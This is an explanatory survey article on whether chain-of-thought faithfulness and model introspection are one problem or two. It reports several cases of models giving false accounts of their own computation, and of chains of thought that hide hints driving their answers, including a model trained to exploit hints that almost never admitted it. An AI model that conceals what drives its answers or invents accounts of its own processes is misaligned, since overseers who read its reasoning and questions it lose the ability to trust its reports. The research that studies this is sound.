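# Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness and Introspective Accuracy: One Problem or Two?

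## Chains of thought and self-reports

A chain of thought is the text a large language model writes as reasoning before its final answer. It is faithful, roughly, when it matches what produced the answer. A self-report is a statement a model makes about its own states, reasons or behaviour, usually when someone asks. Introspective accuracy is the degree to which self-reports correctly describe the model's internal states or processes.

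Researchers have mostly studied chain-of-thought faithfulness and introspective accuracy separately, but the two groups cite some of the same experiments and have recently begun to use the same terms. Whether they are working on one problem depends largely on how a language model turns computation into text.

### How a model produces text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters) and outputs one new token. It then adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs again on the longer sequence, repeating until the text is complete. The model produces all its text this way, including its reasoning and its remarks about itself.

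To produce a new token, the model turns each input token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the two kinds of layer in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers of artificial neurons process the information at each position. After the final layer, the model converts the activations at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token.

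That last step discards a lot of information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, enough to choose among some 30,000 options. In a model that uses 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, the activations at one position in one layer can hold 40,960 bits, or about 2,700 times as much. A model need not use all of that capacity, but the gap is large enough to matter. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess, considers a model whose activations represent several plausible next steps, or uncertainty about which step is right, but whose text contains only the word it outputs.

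Some of the information that doesn't appear in the text remains available to the model. A transformer keeps intermediate results for every earlier position in its key-value cache, and its attention layers read from this cache while the model processes later tokens. A model that has written ten words therefore has access to more information than a reader of those ten words.

Some of what models leave unwritten is reasoning in a fairly ordinary sense. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" without writing anything about Texas. But the researchers found activity inside the model that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the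 Chain of Thought* (2026) collects similar evidence, including findings that some models' activations carry information about whether an answer will be correct before the models write the relevant reasoning.

### The chain of thought

A chain of thought puts some of a model's intermediate work into the text. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, adds the squares of the legs to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. When the model computes the final sum, the 13 is already in the text, and the model takes it as input just as it does the user's 5 and 12.

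This return trip matters because results in a transformer otherwise move only upward, from lower layers to higher ones. Attention layers can fetch material from earlier positions, but they cannot bring a result from a high layer back down to a low one. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that a result can return to the bottom of the stack only if the model writes it out as tokens. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack can perform must therefore pass through the text at some point. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

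It is hard to say in advance how many steps are too many for a model to do in a single pass through its layers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) starts from a mathematical bound on what a single pass can do, but for the models in that paper, the bound applies only when the prompt length is a number with more than 10^34 digits. The bound gives a reason to expect a limit but doesn't help find it for real tasks. On easy tasks, a model may not need the written steps.

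A model may write out its reasoning steps anyway, because a user has told it to think step by step or because of its training. Developers train reasoning models to work at length before they answer, and usually reward them for a good final answer without grading the reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore help produce an answer and still leave out much of what influenced it. This is why "faithful" has two senses: that the answer depends on the written reasoning, and that the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer.

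### Self-reports

Unlike a chain of thought, a self-report is a model's reply to a question about itself: whether it knows some fact, how it would act in some situation, what state it is in, or how it reached an earlier answer. The model generates this reply token by token, as it does all its text.

The working for the triangle comes before the answer and can help produce it. A model's account of how it found the answer usually comes afterwards, so it can be right or wrong about the process but cannot have been part of it. Self-reports can also be about a current state or a future choice, and these too describe something other than their own words.

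A model can draw on several sources when it answers such a question. One is the transcript, which outsiders can also read. Another is its stored activations from earlier positions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found signs that some Claude models use these activations when they judge whether they had meant to write a particular word. A third source is the large body of human writing in the training data, in which people explain how they did things and how it felt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives this third source as a reason to discount self-reports, since a model can produce a fitting first-person description that has no link to its own case. Researchers call a self-report grounded when it does have such a link, so that a different internal state would have led to a different statement.

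In practice the two forms sometimes overlap. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that in a deployed system the text leading up to a self-report could be an inner monologue that the user never sees. A reasoning model asked about itself may well write a chain of thought before it replies. A chain of thought can also contain self-reports, such as "I am not sure about this step".

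### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

One example from 2025 appears in both literatures. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers when it writes no working. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model's network. The substitute is made of 30 million "features", units that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features affected which others on the way to the answer, and called the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

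For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeding a feature for a sum near 92. The other computed only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Both paths went through what the researchers call lookup-table features, which pair a property of the inputs with a property of the output, much as a person who has memorised single-digit sums does not need to count. Together, the two results give 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

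A pupil who adds on paper writes down the 5, carries the 1 and adds it to the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponds to these steps. But when the researchers asked Haiku for the sum in conversation and then asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The researchers also traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

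Their explanation is that the model learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations of their own methods in its training data. It learned to do arithmetic through the automatic adjustment of its internal connections, which never required it to put the method into words. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the same explanation but only as what "may" be the reason.

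The arithmetic half of this finding is fairly well supported. The last-digit feature also appeared in contexts that do not look like addition, such as a list of academic references in which the model had to supply the year of a journal volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to predict the year. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same types of feature, for the ones digit and the tens digit, by looking at individual neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

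The mistaken explanation is less well documented, since it comes from one published exchange with one small model. The graphs are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a good graph captures only a fraction of the computation, so the model could in principle have done some carrying that the graph missed. That seems unlikely, since the two visible paths are enough to give the answer, but the method cannot rule it out.

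### Which kind of failure it was

Barez and colleagues class the addition case as a failure of chain-of-thought faithfulness, specifically a "latent shortcut", in which a model reaches its answer by a route that its written reasoning omits. Lindsey cites the same study in a discussion of introspection, as evidence that models can fail to describe accurately how they calculate. The original researchers connected the case to both topics. They presented it as a capability without "metacognitive" insight, meaning insight into the model's own processes, and referred readers to their section on chain-of-thought faithfulness for related examples. In one of those, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423, but it had no calculator.

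The terms used for chains of thought and for self-reports have since become more similar. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies "faithfulness" to self-reports and reserves "introspection" for those that are both faithful and grounded.

Haiku's reply has features of both a chain of thought and a self-report. It reads like written working, with steps in order that end at the answer, and it leaves out what drove the answer, which is the usual complaint about unfaithful chains of thought. But it replied to a question about the model, and it came after the model had answered 95, so it could not have helped to produce that answer. By the definitions given at the start, it is a self-report.

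The mistake looks worse if the reply is read as a self-report than if it is read as a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues treat a latent shortcut as a mild fault that makes the reasoning "lossy, not false" and still useful with some checking. But as a self-report, the reply is a claim that the model carried a one, and as far as anyone can tell the model didn't.

Suppose the researchers had asked Haiku to work step by step before answering. It might have written the same steps, and each would have become input for the next. The final 95 could then have depended on the written 15 and the written 1, in which case the steps would have accurately described at least part of how Haiku got its answer. The same words can therefore be accurate as a chain of thought even when they are inaccurate as a self-report.

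### One problem or two

Asking whether this is one problem or two means asking three things, and the answers need not agree.

The first question is whether faithfulness and introspective accuracy have the same definition. If each means only that words match the computation they describe, researchers have been measuring one property in two kinds of text. If faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the chain of thought, the definitions differ, because nobody expects an answer to depend on a self-report that comes after it.

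The second question is whether faithfulness and introspective accuracy have the same causes. A model might fail at both because its training data supplies a plausible human explanation in either case. Or the failures might have separate causes. A model could leave a factor out of its written reasoning even though it had access to that information, and it could misdescribe how it added two numbers because no usable record of the process reaches the part of the computation that writes the reply.

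The third question is whether one predicts the other, for example whether Haiku's false account of how it adds should lower trust in a calculation it writes out line by line. Neither a shared definition nor a shared cause would settle this. Two different properties can rise together across models if both improve with general ability, and a common cause can have little effect compared with causes that affect only one of them.

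Whether chain-of-thought faithfulness and introspective accuracy are one problem or two matters to people who oversee AI systems, because they read chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, as Korbak and colleagues recommend, and can also question the model about what it has done. If results on one carry over to the other, a single set of tests can cover both. Otherwise, a model whose written reasoning they have some reason to trust may still give worthless answers when asked to explain its behavior.

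## What it means for a chain of thought to be faithful

Researchers were arguing about faithful explanations before models routinely wrote chains of thought. In 2020, many explanations of a language model's output were heat maps highlighting the important words in the input, or short texts from a separate program. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized the field for confusing two qualities of such explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output.

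An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because they would trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible. But the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can also do harm, for example if a judge believes a false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

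Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinions about an explanation are not evidence of its faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. For example, most schoolteachers would accept Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying the one, but their approval isn't evidence that the model added that way.

Choosing a replacement for human opinion is harder, because nobody can directly compare a model's reasoning process with the text. Researchers instead test for things that should be true if an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. For chains of thought, most tests measure either reliance (whether the answer depends causally on the written reasoning)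 or disclosure (whether the written reasoning mentions the factors that drove the answer).

### Reliance and disclosure

Barez and colleagues suggest a variation on the triangle problem that shows the difference between the two. The correct perimeter is still 30 centimetres, but the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model might work out the third side correctly, copy 32 into its last step, and answer 32 without mentioning the line in the prompt. If the model takes its answer from that last step, changing the written 32 to 31 would change the answer to 31. In that case, the answer relies on a chain of thought that does not disclose where the 32 came from.

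Suppose a prompt falsely gives a sum as 32, and the model writes, "The prompt gives the sum as 32, so I will use that," and answers 32. If someone deleted this sentence, the model could still read the false line in the prompt and might well answer 32 again. In that case, the chain of thought states what drove the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on the chain of thought.

Barez and colleagues use a longer list of requirements: each step must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning and not on some ulterior factor, the reasoning must be complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. Relevance concerns whether the model relies on the reasoning, completeness concerns whether the reasoning discloses what caused the answer, and dependence involves both. Soundness fits less well, since a model that reasons badly and writes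 down its bad reasoning has described itself accurately. Barez and colleagues grant this point but keep soundness on the list.

### Testing reliance by editing the reasoning

The obvious way to test whether a model relies on its reasoning is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

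*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which a model had to answer after seeing none of its chain of thought, then after the first sentence, the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably made no difference. On three sets of school science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

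In another experiment, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find what percentage of the population have at least four. The model had originally multiplied the two figures and chosen 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that this was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The eight question sets ranked in nearly the same order as in the first experiment.

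How much models relied on their written reasoning only partly matched how much it improved their accuracy. Reliance was highest on AQuA, where chains of thought raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. But it was second highest on LogiQA, a set of logic problems, where chains of thought raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a model can follow its written reasoning closely and gain little accuracy from it.

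An answer might also depend on the text in ways that a reader cannot see. The model could encode information in its choice of words, or it could use the extra tokens only as time to compute. Lanham and colleagues tested for hidden information by having another model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed about the same. They tested for the effect of extra computing time by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy was no better than with no reasoning. For this model, the benefit of the reasoning seems to have come from what the sentences meant.

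Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. They suspected that the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning. An experiment with addition problems supports this, since reliance fell as the sums got easier.

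*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) seems to conflict with this, reporting that larger models follow their written steps more. The results may be compatible, because *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its chain of thought from whether a wrong chain of thought constrains what the model writes next. A large model could often do without its reasoning and still follow it closely when it is there.

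A chain of thought can be accurate even if the model relies on it little. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. That text could still correctly describe how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues make the same point about reasoning that comes after the conclusion, and acknowledge that they had no independent way to check the model's internal reasoning.

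### The hint test

To test disclosure, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer, so they usually plant an influence themselves. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Barez and colleagues describe one of the experiments, in which Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong. Accuracy dropped by as much as 36%, and the chains of thought gave reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

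In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the answer and a note that the model could choose whether to use it. The researchers checked whether the model had used the hint, and then whether its chain of thought mentioned it.

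To see how the scoring works, suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. The researchers then ask each question again with a hint that points to a wrong option the model did not choose the first time.

| What the model does when the hint is added | Questions |
|---|---|
| Gives the same answer as before | 60 |
| Switches to the hinted option | 32 |
| Switches to one of the other two options | 8 |

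The raw disclosure rate counts only the 32 cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. In the other 68 cases there is no sign that the hint decided the answer, so there was nothing to disclose. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 7 of the 32 cases, the rate is about 22%.

But models sometimes change their answers at random, so the hint may not have caused all 32 switches. We can estimate how many were random from the 8 switches to other options, which the hint cannot explain. Those were spread over two options, or about 4 each. If the hinted option also received 4 random switches, the hint caused only 28 of the 32, and the corrected rate is 7/28, or 25%.

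Chen and colleagues make this correction by calculating the fraction of switches to the hinted option that the hint caused. The fraction is 1 − q/((n − 2)p), where p is the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, q is the share on which it switches to some other option, and n is the number of options. In the example this is 1 − 0.08/(2 × 0.32), or 0.875, and dividing the raw rate by 0.875 gives 25%. The formula assumes that accidental switches are spread evenly across the available options. If the hinted option is a tempting mistake, the correction will be too small.

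Across all types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hints were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned them, so the models were not leaving the hints out to save space.

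In a further experiment, the team rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the test settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Anthropic acknowledges that the questions behind these numbers were multiple-choice, that the hints were artificial, and that the tasks were easy enough that the models may not have needed to reason in writing. A high rate of mentioning hints would also be weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Barez and colleagues note that a chain of thought can mention the hint and still omit other causes, and a model can mention a hint because it reads it in the prompt, whether or not it has any record of the hint's effect (a form of causal bypassing).

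### Higher rates in open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The apparent improvement from 2025 to 2026 can't be read as a trend, because rates for the same model also differ widely between studies. Young also tested DeepSeek R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Barez and colleagues cite a third study, by Chua and Evans, in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. Young gives several possible reasons for the gap with Chen and colleagues, including more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader standard for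 what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's formula also doesn't correct for accidental switches, although that would tend to lower the rate. Most comparisons between models are therefore safer within a study than across studies.

Even within Young's study, the result depends heavily on the method used to judge whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. The 69.7% comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. A second method searched the same cases for phrases such as "the professor believes", passed only the unclear ones to a panel of three other models, and gave 82.6%. For hints about a professor's opinion, Sonnet 4 gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%, probably because many chains of thought mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Whether such a mention counts as disclosure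 is a question of definition, and the choice can change the result by more than 40 percentage points.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on its type. By Sonnet's judgment, they acknowledged claims about unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but claims that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

### Unfaithfulness without planted hints

Ordinary questions don't contain planted hints, so a low score on the hint test might be a poor guide to faithfulness in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested models without hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, so that a model contradicts itself if it answers No to both.

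Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered No in 126 of 200 attempts, once on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards No and produced arguments to fit.

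One contradiction could be an accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points over ten attempts at each. Its answers to all questions of that kind had to lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 percentage points. And the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that lean.

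By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or 2 of 4,834 pairs. This last figure can't be compared directly with the Anthropic study, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitted about three quarters of the hints, because the percentages have different denominators. The hint test counts only answers that a hidden influence is known to have changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs, including the great majority in which no such influence showed up. Claude may rarely have had a leaning to disclose on these questions, so the 0.04% doesn't show how often it would disclose one.

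The contradictions might also arise because changing a question's wording changes which facts the model recalls, and faithful reasoning from those facts might lead to different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain all the contradictions, partly because they could detect some of the leaning in the model's activations before it wrote any reasoning. They nevertheless describe their results as a measure of "behavioural faithfulness", meaning consistency between what a model writes and how it answers, which a model could have while still misdescribing its internal computation.

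### A formal definition

Most of these tests define faithfulness only by the procedure that measures it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, November 2026) gives a mathematical definition that covers every step of a chain of thought.

Liu and colleagues begin with the argument as written. For each step, a capable language model picks out a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question, is enough to derive it. They call this set the step's semantic support. In the triangle problem, the support for "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" is the earlier step that found the 13, since the question gives the 5 and the 12.

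They then measure how much the model's prediction of each step depends on the steps before it, using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing improves the prediction of another. They split the total into two parts. D₂ is the information from each step's semantic support, and D₁ is the additional information from earlier steps outside it. The unfaithfulness of the chain of thought is D₁/(D₁ + D₂), the share of the dependence that the written argument does not account for. If removing an irrelevant remark from the reasoning shifted the model's prediction of the 30, that shift would count towards D₁.

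This definition combines reliance and disclosure, because the sum measures how much the model relies on its earlier steps and the ratio measures how much of that reliance is undisclosed. To test it, Liu and colleagues gave a model the answer, told it that an expert agreed, and instructed it not to mention this. On Omni-MATH-2, a set of competition mathematics problems, the unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 2.9% to 6.2%, but the score for the whole chain of thought didn't rise. When they gave the model an outline of the reasoning to hide instead, the score for the whole chain did rise, most clearly on questions that required combining several facts, where it went from 26.0% to 32.8%.

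The model also tended to be less certain about answer steps that were more unfaithful, but unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct. A reader therefore can't assume that a model that answers correctly is also describing its reasoning accurately.

However, this definition measures dependence on earlier written steps, so its formula has no separate term for an influence that goes straight from the prompt or the model's training to the answer. A model that prefers option B, and would choose it regardless of what it had written, is unfaithful in the disclosure sense, but that preference adds nothing to D₁.

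### Whether the tests ask too much

Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that researchers could always find cases in which an explanation fails. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ somewhere from the process it explains. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for ways to measure how faithful an explanation is, so that researchers could tell when it is faithful enough to be useful.

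The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes a similar complaint about chains of thought, arguing that the experiments actually test whether the answer depends only on the chain of thought, which is an odd thing to want. People also leave out many influences when they explain a decision, and we don't conclude that their explanations are worthless.

The essay's best argument is about inserted mistakes. Suppose a machine takes control of your voice, makes you say "Everyone in France speaks Italian, and the language most commonly spoken in Paris is", and then leaves you to finish the sentence. If you say "French", you count as unfaithful because your answer does not follow from your stated reasoning. But "French" is correct, and you never believed that reasoning.

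This is a good objection to reading low reliance as dishonesty, at least on easy questions. It also fits Lanham and colleagues' explanation for why larger models relied on their reasoning less. Barez and colleagues accept a related point, that an edited chain of thought may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model's reaction to it reveals little. This is less of a problem when the reasoning is cut short, because the model wrote all the remaining words, and that experiment gave much the same ranking.

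The objection is weaker against the hint test. The essay's author later withdrew its account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment, while standing by the general conclusion. The hint test also does not require a complete explanation. It concerns one factor, which the researchers chose because adding it changed the answer. Anthropic compares the hint to a note with the answer on it that someone slips to a student before an exam. Most people would forgive the student for leaving much out of the written working, but they would expect the student to mention the note.

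Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a more detailed case against the hint test. They argue that a chain of thought has to compress into a few sentences a computation spread over a whole network, so a missing hint may show only that the account is incomplete. If so, the hint should turn up when the model gets more chances to mention it. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the probability that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. When the hint came from a professor, this probability reached nearly 90% for Google's small Gemma 3 model with batches of 16. But when the hint was in metadata, or when black squares marked the suggested answer, extra samples made little difference for any of the three small models they tested.

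So the compression argument holds for only some hints. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. And an overseer usually has only the one chain of thought that preceded the model's action, so it helps little that one of 15 others would have mentioned the hint.

### When measures disagree

Zaman and Srivastava also scored the chains of thought that had failed the hint test using two other methods. The first, a reliance test, replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed chains of thought passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. The second, by Tutek and colleagues, retrains the model to forget the content of a single reasoning step, then checks whether the answer it gives without any reasoning changes.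 For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains of thought that they could score this way passed. The two methods also gave different results from each other. Gemma did comparatively well on the reliance test and badly on the forgetting test, while the Llama models showed the reverse.

They then separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain of thought. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the chain of thought the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the chain of thought the model had written when the hint was present. In each case, they recorded how much the probability of the hinted answer rose. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the chains of thought did not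 mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They are right if faithfulness means that the answer relies on the reasoning, since the reasoning helped produce the answer and was not just a story the model made up after choosing it. But the result also means that the hint changed the answer by changing the reasoning, and that a reader could not have known this. That is still a failure for someone who reads chains of thought to find out what is influencing a model. Barez and colleagues similarly reply that the hint test may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it remains dangerous.

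Much of the disagreement between measures is unsurprising because they measure different things. Replacing the reasoning with dots tests whether the model relies on it, the hint test measures whether the model discloses that it used a hint, and the forgetting method tests whether the model's stored knowledge matches what it wrote.

It is more worrying when two measurements of the same property disagree, as Young's two ways of judging acknowledgment did. Zaman and Srivastava's automated judge agreed with their manual labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the chains of thought it marked as mentioning the hint did, and it found only 31% of those that did. They repeated the dots and forgetting tests on chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. We can be much more confident that many chains of thought don't disclose a hint than about what share do.

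## What it means for a model to introspect accurately

In the hint test, researchers know what the chain of thought should mention. A self-report is harder to check because, if a model says it was thinking about bread, researchers can't tell whether that is true without knowing what was happening inside the model. Lindsey addressed this problem with concept injection, which plants a known internal state much as the hint test plants a known influence. He added the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's activations, asked the model whether it noticed anything, and compared the reply with what he had added.

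A model can output true statements about itself without consulting its internal states, so a correct reply is not enough to show introspection. Lindsey therefore set four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Accuracy requires the model's description of its state to be true. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one is false, but it probably fails on grounding too, since Haiku would likely have recited the textbook method however it had added the numbers. A model could fail on accuracy alone if it registered whether it was confident but had learned the labels backwards, so that it reported doubt when it was confident and confidence when it was in doubt. Its reports would change whenever the state changed, and it wouldn't get them from reading its own text, but they would always be wrong.

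Grounding requires the description to depend causally on the state it describes. Lindsey's example of a failure is a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The statement is true, but the model says it because of its training, not because it has inspected its architecture. A model with a different architecture and the same training would say it too.

Internality requires a state to influence the model's description of it from inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Suppose researchers push a model towards some concept until it mentions the concept in every sentence. The model may then remark that it seems to be obsessed. The remark is true, the model would not have made it without the push, and it describes the obsession as the model's own. But the model could have inferred the obsession from its own text, as anyone reading the transcript could.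 Lindsey saw something like this when he injected "amphitheaters" into a late layer of Claude Opus 4.1. The model denied detecting anything, described its current state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes.

Metacognitive representation requires the model to register the state as its own before or while reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model to say "love", and ask what it is thinking about. The model may naturally begin with "I am thinking about" and then write "love". The report is accurate, the stimulation caused it, and nothing in the earlier text revealed the answer. But the model had not registered anything about itself before it wrote the word. The same stimulation might have led it to complete "My favourite song is about" with "love" too.

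Lindsey did not demonstrate metacognitive representation directly, which he calls an important limitation. His indirect evidence comes from a yes-or-no question. Injecting the pattern for "bread" may push a model to write "bread", but it has no obvious tendency to make the model write "yes". If a model outputs "yes" when researchers inject the pattern and "no" when they inject nothing, it seems to have turned the pattern into some recognition that it has an unexpected thought. Lindsey adds that this recognition might represent only that the thought is unusual in the context, not the whole thought. Much of the later dispute is about whether that is enough.

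*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same four criteria and looks for the internal mechanisms behind the reports. Interventions on components it calls a gate and a router influenced whether a model reports an injection and which position in the text it reports. The study concludes that, before answering, the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it, which it calls a "functional metacognitive interpretation". This is better evidence than the yes-or-no question alone. However, a simple alarm with a mute switch would also process information and regulate its expression, so whether the finding meets the criterion depends on how strictly "metacognitive" is defined.

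### A looser causal definition

Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan propose a less demanding definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This definition keeps the accuracy and grounding requirements but drops internality and metacognitive representation. They call it "lightweight" because it avoids the disputed idea that introspection gives a mind direct access to itself. On some accounts, people also lack such access and understand themselves with the same methods they use to understand others.

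Even the lightweight definition excludes many self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The response described brainstorming, picturing a family of elephants on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not have read anything aloud. Some of the other steps could charitably be matched to something in the network, but by far the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

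In the case they accept, the model estimated its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model has no direct access to this setting. When they set it low and asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether it was high or low, the model answered that its recent responses had been consistent and not especially creative, so the temperature was probably low. That was correct, and the temperature really did cause the report, because it shaped the text from which the model drew its conclusion. (With the same prompt and a high temperature, the model gave a rambling reply and no accurate estimate.)

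Lindsey's definition excludes the temperature case because the causal path to the model's answer runs through its own output. The disagreement is over whether an inference that any reader of the transcript could have made counts as introspection, not over how the model got its answer. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, say it doesn't. They would require the model's method to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes no more computation.

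The essay *skepticism about introspection in llms* similarly argues that the lightweight definition is plausible only if someone specifies which causal processes count. For example, a researcher could read a model's activations and put the findings in the model's prompt. If the model repeated those findings, its self-report would be accurate and caused by its internal state, but it would be strange to call that introspection. Lindsey's stricter definition is more useful for anyone who hopes self-reports will reveal something that isn't already in the transcript.

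### How concept injection works

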